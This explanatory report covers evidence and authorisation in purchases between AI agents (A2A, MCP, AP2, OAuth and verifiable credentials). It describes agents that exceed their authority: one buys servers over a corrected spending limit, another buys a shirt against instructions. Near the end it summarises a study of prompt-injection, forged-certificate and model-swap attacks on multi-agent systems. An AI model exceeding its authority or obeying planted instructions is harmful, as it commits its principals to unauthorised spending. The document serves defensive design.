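Tracing usually relies on W3C Trace Context, a web standard. The first system gives a request a 32-character trace ID and sends it in a header with a shorter ID for the step that made the call. The next system keeps the trace ID, records the caller's step as the parent of its own, and passes on the trace ID and its own step ID when it calls another system. OpenTelemetry, an open-source toolkit, collects the resulting records. Its conventions for AI agents standardise the names of details such as the agent, the model, the tool called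 and the amount of text processed, so that monitoring products from different makers can read them.

In the server purchase, tracing could solve two of the arbitrator's problems. If both companies logged the same trace IDs, the arbitrator could match their entries even if the companies used different names for the agent. The parent links would also give a partial order of events without relying on either company's clock, because the seller's agent cannot have processed an offer before the buyer's agent sent it. But the arbitrator still couldn't tell whether the correction or the acceptance came first unless the buyer had connected its permissions system to the same trace.

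Engineers developed tracing to find faults, and it works when the operators all want to find the same fault. In a dispute they don't, and this matters in several ways:

- The header is unsigned, so a company can drop it, change it or create false records under the same ID.
- The W3C standard lets a system at the edge of a secure network replace an incoming trace ID with a new one for security reasons, and the boundary between two companies is an obvious place to do this.
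- Many operators keep only a sample of their traces to save money.
- Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, the text of prompts and replies is left out unless the operator opts in.
- Each company sends its records to its own monitoring system. A shared ID shows which records belong together, but neither company has to hand over its half.

### Why the agents stay opaque

A2A keeps agents opaque to each other by design. Agents work together using the skills they declare and the information they exchange, without revealing their reasoning, plans, memory or tools. A2A's project page describes the protocol as a way to connect agents that different companies have built and run on separate servers. Few companies would connect their agents if it meant exposing their instructions, pricing rules and software or, for buyers, their spending limits.

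A2A omits information that could help someone explain an outcome later. It does not transmit an agent's instructions or the information behind its claims. A2A's agent card has no field for the underlying model, so a company cannot learn from it whether the other side's agent ran on a stronger model than its own. If the seller's agent consulted other agents or tools before naming a price, the buyer sees only the price.

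Approvals can also go unrecorded. An agent that needs permission to continue can set the task to "authorisation required" and explain what it needs. The seller's agent could have used this to make the buyer confirm the purchase, which might have prompted the buyer to recheck its limit. By default, though, permission arrives outside the protocol, and the agent may continue once permission is given, without waiting for another message. The task might then show that the seller's agent asked for approval, but not who gave it or on what terms.

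Each company could store its agent's instructions, limits and tool results in a sealed record that only an arbitrator may open, which would keep them hidden from the other company. A2A neither prevents nor provides for this. A company would have to commit to such a record before the deal, because once there is a dispute, the side with the weaker case has a strong reason not to produce one.

### When the seller offers a tool instead of an agent

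A seller without an agent of its own can still sell to a buyer's agent by exposing its catalogue or ordering system as a tool through MCP. The A2A specification treats the two protocols as complementary, with MCP covering how an agent uses a tool or data source and A2A covering how agents work with each other as peers. With MCP, the seller's system describes each tool and the inputs it takes. The buyer's agent calls the tool with values for those inputs and receives a result.

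An order placed this way is easier to audit than a conversation. An ordering tool might take a product code, a quantity and a price in labelled fields, so an auditor can compare the price directly with a limit and has no offers and counter-offers to reconstruct. But the two companies can still interpret a field differently. MCP standardises the call but not how long either side keeps a record of it. As with A2A, the seller cannot see the buyer's authority.

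One deal may involve both protocols. The seller's agent could agree on $14,500 through A2A and then use MCP to enter the order in the seller's own system, where the buyer cannot see it. Ghumare reports that developers complain that each layer produces its own logs. He recommends labelling trace records with the task and context IDs from the start. Without those labels, even the seller might struggle to show which conversation led to which order.

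### Should the protocol do more?

Protocols for business between agents leave out much of what accountability needs, which can be defended on the grounds that a messaging standard should do one job and leave evidence to other layers. A2A treats agents as ordinary business applications and relies on existing web security. Email does not preserve proof of a contract by itself, and companies have built archives around it. Many exchanges need no proof at all. For example, an agent that asks for a weather forecast would gain nothing from a signed receipt.

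The reply is convincing about retention periods, which depend on the country and the industry, and about spending limits, which belong in each company's own systems. It is less convincing about times and signatures, because A2A does more than transport messages. It also defines tasks, statuses and histories, and sets out an exact procedure for signing cards. Optional fields for a message's time and signature would have been little burden to those who didn't need them. Without common fields, each pair of companies has to agree on its own, and a shared protocol is supposed to save them that work.

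Extensions could fill the gap without a new version of A2A. A server can declare on its card that an extension is mandatory, and must then return an error to a client that doesn't support it. A marketplace could use this to require all its sellers to exchange signed and dated offers. A buyer has less leverage, because if its agent asks for a version of an extension that the server doesn't support, the server should normally ignore the request and carry on. The buyer's agent therefore has to check that the replies contain the signatures it wanted.

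### After the server purchase

Suppose the two agents used A2A without extensions or shared tracing, and the seller stored its tasks in a database. The marketplace might hold further evidence, such as verified accounts, but it would collect this under its own rules, not A2A's. The table shows what evidence each company would have on each of the eight questions for an auditable deal.

| Question | What the buyer holds | What the seller holds | Does A2A ensure a "yes"? |
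|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Parties | The seller's card, if saved; company name and signature optional | The credentials that the buyer's agent used; no card | Partly |
| 2. Authority | The old $20,000 limit in the agent's log; the correction in the permissions system | Nothing | No |
| 3. Terms | Any messages and artifacts it saved | The task, with whatever messages and artifacts it kept | No |
| 4. Context | Its own log of interruptions, retries and approvals | The task's latest status and its own internal logs | No |
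| 5. Order | Times from its own clock | Times from its own clock, including that of the latest status | No |
| 6. Integrity | Unsigned copies, apart from the card if the seller signed it | Unsigned records that it can edit | No |
| 7. Completeness | No outside check on its agent | No outside check on its agent | No |
| 8. Joint use | Task and message IDs that match the seller's, if saved | Task and message IDs that match the buyer's, if kept | Partly: the IDs help to join the records, but a test of the spending rule needs the buyer's private data |

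## What do agent payment protocols record?

Under A2A, an agent can accept an offer without signing anything. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds a signature at the checkout, where the buyer commits to the seller's final terms. Google announced AP2 in September 2025, and *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes its second version. Companies can use AP2 as an extension to A2A or with the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for online checkouts.

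AP2 has two kinds of mandate. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent buys, and the Payment Mandate covers how it pays. The first version had three, called Intent, Cart and Payment Mandates (Mehrotra, 2025, *Agent Payments Protocol*). The old names still appear in documents that build on AP2.

### The five roles

AP2 divides a purchase among five roles, and one company can fill several of them:

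- The shopping agent finds products, assembles the order and makes the purchase.
- The merchant supplies the final terms and fulfils the order.
- The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the buyer's means of payment and releases it for a particular purchase.
- The merchant payment processor takes the payment for the merchant.
- The trusted surface is a screen that shows the buyer what they are about to authorise and collects their consent.

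AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably stop planted instructions from manipulating an agent. It therefore treats every agent, including the buyer's own, as a potential attacker. The trusted surface must not use a language model, and conventional code has to check the mandates.

### A purchase step by step

Suppose that a manager at the buyer is available to approve the final deal in the server purchase. The process would run like this:

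1. The seller draws up a checkout, which states the final items and price, and signs it.
2. The buyer's agent prepares both mandates. The Checkout Mandate contains the signed checkout and its hash. The Payment Mandate contains the payee, the amount, the means of payment and the same hash, but not the list of goods.
3. The trusted surface shows the mandates to the manager, confirms who they are and produces the signed versions.
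4. The credential provider checks the Payment Mandate and releases a payment token for this purchase.
5. The seller checks the Checkout Mandate against its own checkout and passes the token to its processor, which confirms that the token belongs to this checkout.
6. The seller signs a Checkout Receipt and the processor signs a Payment Receipt. Each gives the result, the issuer, the time and the hash of the mandate it answers.

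The shared hash prevents anyone from using a payment approved for one order to pay for another. It also lets the payment companies do their checks without seeing what is in the order. A payment company could try to guess the contents by hashing likely baskets until one matched, so AP2 requires the seller to use a signature that includes a random element.

"Signed by the user" can mean two things in AP2. The user may sign with a digital credential from an issuer that the seller trusts, or the company that provides the agent may collect the user's consent and sign with its own key. In the second case, an arbitrator would have proof that the provider vouched for the manager's approval, which is weaker evidence than the manager's own signature if the provider is under suspicion.

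### Signing limits in advance

AP2 adds fairly little to an ordinary online purchase when the user approves the final order, and, according to the specification, a conventional checkout can often take its place. Its more distinctive mode is for purchases made while the user is away. The user signs "open" mandates that set limits and name the agent's public key. Once the agent has a checkout that fits those limits, it signs "closed" mandates for that order with its own key. The seller and the payment companies receive the relevant open and closed mandates and compare them.

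The available limits are mostly about money. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lets the user restrict the amount, payees, means of payment and payment date, and set a total budget for repeated purchases. The *Checkout Mandate* lets the user restrict only which merchants the agent may use and which items it may buy, in what quantity. Neither has a standard limit for delivery dates or warranties.

The documentation is still inconsistent in places. For example, it defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents but gives 100.50 as an example. A buyer who entered 20000 to mean $20,000 would have authorised only $200, and software that read cents as dollars could allow a hundred times the intended amount.

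The agent reveals only the limits that a particular check requires. The spending limit is in AP2's Payment Mandate, which is meant for the payment companies, so the seller doesn't normally need to see it. A seller that processes its own payments would see the limit only after the two sides had agreed on a price, but it could still use that information in the next negotiation.

### Checking the evidence in a dispute

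AP2 lists five checks for an arbitrator, or whoever else examines the evidence.

| Check | What it establishes if it passes |
|---|---|
| The Checkout Mandate has valid signatures and the order meets any item and merchant limits | The user approved this order, or approved limits that allow it |
| A fresh hash of the seller's signed checkout matches the hash in the mandate | Nobody changed the goods, price or terms after the mandate was signed |
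| The Checkout Receipt contains the hash of this Checkout Mandate | The seller's response was to this mandate |
| The Payment Mandate matches the same checkout | The payment was for this order |
| The Payment Receipt contains the hash of this Payment Mandate | The processor's response was to this payment authorisation |

For the Payment Mandate, the list refers to the processor's rules, which cover the link to the checkout. Read literally, it omits the most important check in the server purchase, which compares the amount with the spending limit. That check is in the credential provider's rules, so an arbitrator should apply those as well.

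If everything passes, the specification treats the mandates as evidence of what the user and the other parties saw. This is strong evidence when the user approved the final order. In Google Cloud's example for the first version of AP2, a shopper wants teal shoes, sees blue ones on the screen and approves them anyway. The merchant can prove that the shopper approved the blue pair. When the agent signs alone, the user has seen only the limits, so the evidence cannot show that they would have wanted this particular order.

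### The server purchase with mandates

Suppose instead that the buyer signed open mandates on the first day, with a $20,000 maximum, and left the agent to negotiate. The agent later signs for $14,500. The credential provider checks that this is within the $20,000 maximum and releases the payment. The deal passes every check an arbitrator could run.

With the mandates on record, the seller could not later claim that the price was $16,000, and the buyer could not claim that it had authorised only $10,000 at the start. The seller may not complete a checkout without a valid mandate, so the purchase depends on a check outside the buyer's agent. But if the agents had already written "we accept" in their messages, refusing the mandate would stop the checkout without necessarily undoing the agreement.

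No mandate would show the correction to $10,000, because the buyer made it in its permissions system. AP2 could weaken the buyer's case, since the only signed limit would be the mistaken one. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* recommends that shopping agents give users a way to manage active mandates, but AP2's rules for the companies that verify a mandate include no check on whether the user has withdrawn it. Signing a second mandate for $10,000 would not be enough, because the agent would then hold two valid mandates and AP2 leaves the choice between them to the agent's software.

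Expiry dates offer some protection. AP2 recommends that an open mandate last only as long as the task requires, and the one in its example lasts an hour. If the buyer had issued a new mandate each morning with the current limit from its permissions system, the agent would have used the old limit for a day at most. A manager asked to approve the final checkout might also have noticed the price.

The mandates also omit the bargaining, including the $16,000 quotation and the $13,500 counter-offer. They don't record rival suppliers' proposals, the claims the seller's agent made about the servers, or either agent's instructions. An auditor who suspected that the buyer's agent had taken the first offer, or that the seller had exaggerated, would again have to rely on the unsigned A2A messages.

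The companies could close part of this gap by having the seller include a hash of the full conversation in the checkout, since AP2 doesn't dictate what a checkout contains. The seller's signature and the buyer's agent's signature on the Checkout Mandate would both cover that hash. If either company later produced a different transcript, the other could show that it didn't match the hash. The hash would be useless if both had deleted the conversation.

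### What AP2 leaves to others

The specification excludes four matters that an arbitrator would care about:

- **Delegation between agents.** If the buyer's purchasing agent handed the task to a specialist hardware agent, AP2 would not define how to pass on the mandate or record the handover.
- **Retention.** AP2 does not set how long anyone must keep the evidence. It does explain what to keep, which is the mandates in their original encoded form along with the data needed to read them. A company that saved only the price and date in a database could not recompute the hashes.
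- **Retrieval.** The shopping agent and the merchant have the Checkout Mandate, while the payment companies have the Payment Mandate. A card network investigating a complaint about the wrong goods would therefore have to ask one of the first two for the order. The specification notes that an automated way to do this would be very useful but does not define one.
- **The decision.** AP2's documentation presents the mandates as supporting evidence, which a card network can compare with the complaint. The network's own rules determine who pays.

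AP2 calls the result a "non-repudiable picture of the transaction". This is a fair description for the checkout, as long as someone can still produce the records that make it up.

### "Find me a shirt, but do not buy it"

*An AI agent spent your money can anyone prove you authorised it*, an essay published by Stuff in August 2026, describes a dispute that the companies' records don't settle, even though they are all accurate. Its author, Aashis Luitel, teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands. In his example, a user tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The retailer's records show an order from the user's account, the agent provider's show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's show the charge, but nothing connects the charge to the task.

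The likely cause is a standing permission. The user may have given the agent access to the retailer weeks earlier, and this access still works. The retailer sees a valid login and cannot know about today's restriction.

Luitel sets five conditions for resolving such cases, and AP2 v0.2 meets them to different degrees.

Luitel wants a verifiable link between the user's account, the agent and the task. An open mandate provides much of this link, because it combines the user's or provider's signature, the agent's key and the limits. Luitel also wants the provider to preserve the user's original request, so that an investigator can check whether the agent translated it correctly. AP2 does not cover how the agent turns a request into a mandate, and the mandates have no field for the user's own words.

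**Limits specific to the task.** AP2 mandates can specify a maximum price, a merchant or a list of items. There is no "search only" mandate, but none is needed if every seller requires a mandate before selling. An agent asked only to search for shirts could still buy one if the user had previously signed an open mandate for shirts under $30 that had not expired. The agent could use that mandate, and the purchase would pass the checks.

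Luitel suggests linking the whole transaction with a random task reference that travels with every request and appears in every company's records. AP2's shared hash links the checkout and the payment, but it doesn't exist until the seller has drawn up the checkout, so it doesn't cover the earlier search and negotiation.

AP2 does well at checking purchases in advance, since the seller and the payment companies must verify the mandates before they proceed. It does not check earlier actions, such as an agent disclosing a budget to a seller.

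AP2 makes alterations to a record detectable, but not deletions. If a company deletes a mandate, nobody can tell unless another party kept a copy or a receipt that refers to it.

Luitel concludes that AP2 meets some of his requirements but does not specify who bears the loss, how long companies must keep evidence, or how anyone can retrieve it. That seems right, and the standing mandate is a further weakness because AP2 proves that some authority covered the purchase, but not that the user gave that authority for this task.

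### Other commerce and payment protocols

UCP covers the stages of a checkout. Stripe's *Machine payments and the protocols behind agentic commerce* describes it as a set of interfaces for exchanges between an agent and a seller, with the basket stored in the seller's existing systems. UCP's optional AP2 extension adds the signatures. According to UCP's *AP2 Mandates* (2026), the seller signs the checkout, and the Checkout Mandate must include that signature, so the signature from the buyer's side also covers the seller's commitment. Businesses declare whether they support the extension, and a UCP purchase without it produces no mandate.

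OpenAI and Stripe developed the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP). According to AAIF's *How does agentic commerce work*, OpenAI first built it around purchases inside ChatGPT, then narrowed it to product discovery in March 2026, leaving merchants to run their own checkouts. Evidence of the final order is therefore mainly in each merchant's systems. ACP's original payment design used a token that limited the payment to one merchant and a maximum amount but did not record the user's instructions.

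Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol is mainly for recognising agents. An agent signs its web requests so that a merchant can check that they come from an agent Visa has approved. This would help to establish which agent made the request, but signing a request does not amount to signing the terms of a deal.

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent is closer to AP2. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, considers the two complementary. He says AP2 standardises how a user's consent is defined and communicated, while Verifiable Intent standardises how that consent becomes evidence that others can verify. The two overlap, however, because AP2's mandates already serve as evidence. In *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, McConvey (2026) reports an effort to make such systems work together.

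Two newer proposals deal with problems that AP2 leaves open. In September 2026, EMVCo, which manages technical standards for card payments, published a draft for "Intent Services", where payment companies could register, retrieve and update what a consumer has authorised. It is meant for authority that changes or gets used up over time, such as a cumulative budget. In the server purchase, a credential provider that consulted such a service before releasing the payment could have found the $10,000 limit. But this is a draft for consumer cards, and the buyer would have had to connect its permissions system to the service. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) notes that merchants, card issuers and networks do not routinely exchange this information today.

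American Express published a framework called Intent Intelligence in October 2026. It records the customer's instructions, has the customer approve them, and creates an ID and a token that represent them. According to The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework*, the main difference from current systems is that the card issuer receives the approved instructions before the agent buys anything. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reports that the framework has no live integrations yet. American Express also warns that its planned protection against agent errors may not cover instructions such as "best" or "really nice", which nobody can verify. A business that tells its agent to get "a good price" would have the same problem.

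### Purchase orders, delivery and credit

When a company buys servers, it typically issues a purchase order, receives the goods, checks the invoice against both and pays weeks later. AP2's examples are much simpler. In one, a shopper authorises $199 for a pair of trainers and the card payment follows at once.

Some of AP2 works well for deals between companies. The seller's signed checkout and the buyer's signed mandate provide the unambiguous acceptance that A2A lacks. The checkout could also include a purchase order number, credit terms and a precise definition of the delivery deadline. AP2 allows new means of payment, and a Payment Mandate can specify a later payment date.

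Other parts of AP2 fit poorly. The Payment Mandate names the payee but has no standard field for the buyer's company or for the position of the employee who approved the purchase. The limit on goods uses a list of acceptable product IDs, which suits a catalogue better than a server configuration that the agents negotiate. An open mandate for goods can't be split across several checkouts. If only eight of ten servers arrive, AP2 has no standard document for the part delivery or the reduced invoice.

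Companies can define additional limits, such as a latest delivery date, but AP2 requires every company that checks the mandate to treat a limit it does not recognise as a failure. This is safe, but it prevents a buyer from introducing its own procurement rules unless the seller or the payment companies adopt them too.

The lack of delivery evidence is the most serious gap for procurement. A Checkout Receipt confirms that the seller accepted the mandate, not that the seller shipped anything. *VCAP-AP2* (Stone, 2026) proposes a way to add this evidence. A service agreement would list what the seller must deliver and how to verify it, and would include hashes of the AP2 mandates. After delivery, a verifier would sign a statement that the goods passed or failed, with the time and a hash of the proof. The payment system would then receive a separate signed instruction to release, refund or hold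 the money. If the verifier didn't respond in time, the system could not make up a result, and the money should stay on hold where the payment method allows it.

This suits procurement better than a card payment at the checkout, though the verifier's signature would prove only what the verifier reported. Software might be able to check a digital file on delivery, but someone still has to open the boxes if the goods are servers, and the companies have to agree on who does it. Stone's document is an individual draft, not an adopted internet standard, and it still uses the mandate names from AP2's first version.

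### AP2 at the FIDO Alliance

Google no longer controls AP2's development alone. In April 2026, FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that it would develop specifications for purchases by agents, starting from Google's AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. Mastercard and Visa members chair the payments working group. FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes the two contributions as a foundation to evaluate and develop further, so the final standard may differ from v0.2.

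The work was still under way in September 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve*. A company that adopts AP2 now should therefore store its mandates with a copy of the specification it used. Each mandate includes a version number for its format, but an arbitrator who reads one years later will also need that version's rules.

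## How can a company verify whose agent it faces and what that agent may agree to?

A seller receives a payment mandate only at checkout. By then, the seller in the server purchase has spent days quoting prices and may have set stock aside for a buyer it knows only by an account name. It needs proof of which company the agent represents, which agent is acting, and what that agent may currently commit the company to.

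Proof of an agent's identity is easy to mistake for proof of its authority. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* distinguishes authentication, which establishes identity, from authorisation, which determines whether a particular action is allowed. An agent can hold a valid credential and still lack authority for a specific request, as the buyer's agent did on the last day.

### Certificates and signed requests

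A certificate is a statement, signed by an organisation called a certificate authority, that ties a name to a public key. If the buyer's agent signs its requests with the matching secret key, the seller can check that signature using the public key in the certificate, and can check the authority's signature on the certificate itself. How reliably this identifies the buyer depends on the checks the authority made before issuing the certificate.

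Companies often use mutual TLS, in which both ends of an encrypted connection identify themselves with certificates. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, considers this alone insufficient for agents. One difficulty is that the certificate may identify only the server at the other end, which could be running hundreds of agents for different departments or customers.

To tell agents apart, a company can use SPIFFE, an open standard that automatically gives each running program a short-lived identity document. According to *AI Identity*, the payments company Block uses it in production alongside other identity standards. But *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, explains that SPIFFE doesn't extend easily to deals between companies. SPIFFE verifies a program using access to the infrastructure it runs on, and a seller doesn't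 have that access to the buyer's servers. The seller therefore has to decide whether to trust the issuer of the buyer's identity documents.

Under a proposal called Web Bot Auth, an agent that uses ordinary websites signs each request so that the site can recognise the agent whatever network it uses. The signature identifies the platform that runs the agent, so if the buyer rented its agent from a software vendor, the seller might learn the vendor's name but not the buyer's.

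MCP, the protocol that connects agents to tools, has relied on a method that lets any software register with a server and receive credentials immediately. South warns that this creates large numbers of anonymous clients with no link to a developer or company. An agent registered this way could prove that it was the same agent a seller had dealt with before, but the seller still wouldn't know whom to bill.

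### Access tokens and delegation

OAuth is the usual standard for giving software limited access to an online service. An authorisation server issues an access token, which the software presents with each request. The token can specify who issued it, which service it is for, what it permits and when it expires.

*Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that people commonly give an agent their own password and that this undermines accountability. If the purchasing manager did this, the seller's log would show the manager accepting $14,500, and nobody could tell from the log whether a person or an agent had accepted. South calls this impersonation and recommends explicit delegation, with a token that names both the manager who granted the authority and the agent using it.

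Anyone who obtains an ordinary "bearer" token can use it, and NIST notes that people often leave tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. In a dispute, the buyer could claim that a thief had accepted the price. The remedy is to tie the token to a secret key that the agent must prove it holds. The buyer would then have to argue that someone stole the key as well.

Permissions also tend to be too broad. A token that permits an agent to "place orders" doesn't specify quantities or prices. NIST points to an extension of OAuth called Rich Authorization Requests, which allows much more specific permissions. A buyer could use it to authorise the purchase of ten servers from one supplier.

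Suppose the purchasing agent hands the negotiation to a specialist hardware agent. The hardware agent should receive only the permissions it needs, and the seller should be able to trace them back to the manager. One of the two main ways to do this is token exchange, in which the purchasing agent asks the authorisation server for a narrower token for the hardware agent. This keeps control in one place and makes permissions easier to withdraw, but it adds a delay at each handover. The other is to use newer token formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits, which let the purchasing agent add restrictions to its own token and pass it on without contacting the server. That suits fast-moving groups of agents, but the server may have no record of which restricted copies exist when it needs to cancel them.

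### Credentials for companies that have never met

OAuth works well when both sides already trust the same authorisation server, as they usually do inside one company. South finds that OAuth may be inadequate when a task crosses company boundaries, involves a highly autonomous agent or continues after the user has left, all of which apply to the server purchase.

Verifiable credentials are meant to work between parties that have not dealt with each other before. An issuer signs a statement about a company or agent, and the holder can present it to anyone who has the issuer's public key. A marketplace could certify that a key belongs to a registered company with a good payment record, and a seller could check this without contacting the buyer's systems. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes combining such credentials with identifiers that agents control themselves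 and a directory for finding agents. South describes KYAPay, a protocol that puts verified identity details and payment information in a single token so that an agent can deal with a service where its principal has no account.

With these designs, the seller still has to decide which issuers to trust. A credential from a marketplace with strict checks is more reliable than one from a firm that certifies anyone who pays, even though both use the same cryptography.

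### From the manager to the seller

The table shows how the authority for the server purchase is passed on at each handover. We assume that the buyer uses token exchange and that the seller obtained the public key of the buyer's authorisation server from the marketplace.

| Step | What happens | What the seller can check |
|---|---|---|
| Manager to purchasing agent | The manager signs in and authorises the agent to buy servers. The authorisation server issues a token naming both. | Nothing yet, because the agent uses this token inside the buyer's company |
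| Purchasing agent to hardware agent | The server replaces the token with a narrower one, for this seller and these goods only. | Nothing directly; it will rely on the server to have narrowed the permissions correctly |
| Hardware agent to seller | The agent signs its acceptance of $14,500 and attaches the narrower token. | That the buyer's server issued the token, that it is meant for this seller and has not expired, that it covers the purchase, and that this agent holds the key named in it |
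| Manager's correction | The manager lowers the limit in the permissions system. | Nothing, unless the buyer withdraws the token or notifies the seller |

The seller has to trust the buyer's authorisation server for the first two steps. If the server names a manager who never approved anything, the token will still pass the seller's checks. The seller also can't tell from the token whether the manager was allowed to spend that much under the buyer's own rules.

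Companies may not carefully control the agents they vouch for. National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) cites a report by the software company Gravitee in which only 14.4% of organisations said their agents go live with full security approval. The figure comes from a vendor and covers approval before launch, not whether a company could trace an agent's action back to a person.

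### When the limit changes during a deal

All of these credentials describe what was true when someone issued them. A token with the original $20,000 limit would therefore look just as valid after the correction, the same weakness an AP2 mandate has. South describes withdrawing authority from chains of agents as a critical and largely unsolved problem.

The simplest protection, as with mandates, is a short expiry. It works only if the authorisation server looks up the current limit at each renewal instead of just extending the old token. In a negotiation that lasts for days, the agent has to keep renewing its token, and it can't continue if the server is unavailable. Even an hour is long enough to close a deal, so if the manager made the correction ten minutes before the acceptance, the purchase might still have gone through.

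The buyer could instead publish a status list showing which credentials it has withdrawn. This lets the buyer cancel a token before it expires, but only if the seller checks the list before accepting an order, and a saved copy of the list may be out of date. A list that shows only "valid" or "withdrawn" also cannot show a new limit, so the buyer would have to withdraw the $20,000 token and issue another for $10,000. If the manager changed the limit only in the permissions system, as in the server purchase, the list would not change unless someone had connected the two systems.

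Notifications can be faster than lists. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets one system alert others to security events, such as a withdrawn permission, in near real time. But the seller has to receive and act on these notifications, and a buyer with hundreds of suppliers would need all of them to do so. Cancelling the purchasing agent's access may also leave the hardware agent with a working token. South notes that there is no clear way to pass a cancellation down a chain of tokens that agents have restricted and handed on by themselves.

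Checking an agent's authority again just before it commits deals with the problem most directly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues for checking authority at each action instead of relying on a broad credential granted at the start. In the server purchase, the agent would have checked its limit again before accepting $14,500, seen that the limit was $10,000, and stopped.

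The check should be independent of the agent. South recommends a component outside the agent that intercepts each request and asks a separate service for a decision. The buyer could also have that service issue the final approval. The agent would submit the seller's quotation, and the service would compare the price with the current limit and sign an approval for that quotation alone. The same system would record the correction and the decision in order, so the arbitrator could tell which came first without comparing two companies' clocks.

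The drawbacks are that no purchase can close while the approval service is down, and each one takes slightly longer. The limit could still change before the seller receives the approval, so the approval should expire within minutes. Above all, the seller has to refuse any acceptance that arrives without an approval. Otherwise the agent could still write "we accept" and leave the companies to argue about whether that was binding.

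A person could make the final check on a large purchase. South describes a standard, CIBA, for sending an approval request to the user's device so that the agent can continue with other work while it waits. Reid and colleagues suggest that the marketplace could also impose a cooling-off period before deals become final. In the server purchase, this would have given the manager time to notice the price, but the seller would have had to hold stock for an order that might be cancelled.

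Other limits reduce the damage but don't fix the delay. South suggests credentials that allow only a fixed number of operations. A token valid for one acceptance would stop the agent from repeating its mistake with five more suppliers, though the first $14,500 purchase would still go through.

For routine purchases, hour-long tokens and a limit on the number of orders are probably enough. For anything the buyer can't easily cancel, the fresh check seems worth doing, since the other methods all leave a period in which the old limit still works.

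### What the seller can know about the limit

The buyer wants to keep its spending limit secret from the seller, so its agent cannot prove its authority in the most obvious way, by putting the limit in the token for the seller to compare with the price.

An approval for a single quotation avoids this. The seller learns only that the buyer's approval service accepted $14,500 at a certain time, not how much more it would have accepted. Cryptographic methods such as zero-knowledge proofs could also show that a price is within the buyer's limit without revealing the limit, but South considers combining them with existing identity standards a significant challenge.

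A seller can work out the buyer's limit even from yes-or-no answers if it can ask often enough. It could request confirmation at $18,000, then at $16,000, and keep narrowing the range. The approval service should therefore answer only the buyer's own agent, and release an approval only after the agents have agreed on terms.

The seller can learn what the buyer's system authorised, but it also can't check whether the hidden limit is the one the manager intended. On the first day, an approval service would have correctly confirmed that $14,500 was within the limit, because its records listed the mistaken limit of $20,000.

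### Agent Trust Infrastructure

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) combines several of these mechanisms in one system and tests it against attacks. Each company runs its own certificate authority, which can issue certificates only to that company's agents. Companies that want to deal with each other exchange their authorities' public keys, so they don't need a common authority. Software outside the agent checks each incoming request and blocks tool calls that break a rule.

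The design also lets the caller's company record in the agent's identity token its approved model, its list of tools and a hash of its instructions. Each request then has to carry a signed report of what the agent is running now, which the receiving company compares with the token. This would give the receiving company the information about the other side's model that A2A's agent card leaves out, while the hash keeps the instructions private.

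To test the approach, Nguyen and Husain simulated eight universities, each with a team of five agents handling matters such as admissions and financial aid. They ran 14 kinds of attack on five small or older models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Most of the attacks took place within one university and the rest between two. Each attack had five wordings and three repetitions per model.

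With no protection, 43% of attacks failed, mostly because the model itself refused. With all the blocking checks on, 84% failed. Two ways of checking identity had clear effects:

- Requests from an outsider with no credentials failed 20% of the time without protection and every time once agents had to sign.
- Forged certificates failed 56% of the time when the system checked only the agent's key, and every time once it also checked who had issued the certificate.

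Nothing stopped attackers from secretly replacing an agent's model until the system began comparing the running model with the approved one. With that check in place, the attack always failed. Normal tasks succeeded about as often as before (92% against 91%), and the checks took about 174 microseconds per request.

Rules about what an agent may do were less reliable than checks on who it was. One attack told another university's agent to change its own records without authorisation. The rule against this raised the attack's failure rate from 16% to 71%, but some attempts still succeeded because the rule applied only when the agent made a particular database call. Instructions planted in the data an agent reads succeeded about half the time with or without the checks, since a correctly identified agent can still be manipulated.

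The overall figures need some caution. For three of the 14 attacks, Nguyen and Husain inferred some of the results from how the checks work instead of measuring them. On the other 11, the failure rate rose from 40% to 80%. Five AI models judged whether each attack had succeeded, and four of them were also being tested. Most of the attacks were ones the checks were designed to stop, so the 84% does not estimate how often the system would protect a real company.

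The tests also provide little evidence about the most useful feature for two companies, the check on what the caller is running. The researchers tested a simulation in which a single program ran all eight universities and checked the agents' setups itself. They did not test the software they released for real use. In real use, the report on an agent's setup comes from the computer that runs the agent. The report can expose an intruder who changes the model on an otherwise honest company's system, but a company that wanted to deceive its counterparty could falsify it. Nguyen and Husain suggest special hardware as a stronger safeguard but haven't built it.

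The server purchase would have exposed another gap in the simulation, which had no delegation tokens because one program could see every handover. The simulation tested withdrawal only by cutting off an entire partner organisation, never by lowering an agent's limit partway through a task. The rule that other organisations may read records but never change them would also need rewriting for trade, because trade means placing an order in someone else's system.

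### Where NIST's work stands

Companies that want an official standard will have to wait. NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, according to National Law Review, with priorities that include industry-led standards, open protocols and research on security and identity. The same month, NIST published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper that consists mostly of questions, including whether an agent's identity details should be fixed or last only for a task, whether they should be tied to an organisation, and how companies should issue and withdraw keys.

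The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to a conference session description, Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST has since released a summary of the comments and set up an online resource hub. Its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (the page now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", to mean AI), still lists the project as soliciting comments. NIST has yet to publish a draft project description, and a demonstration of how the standards work in practice would follow.

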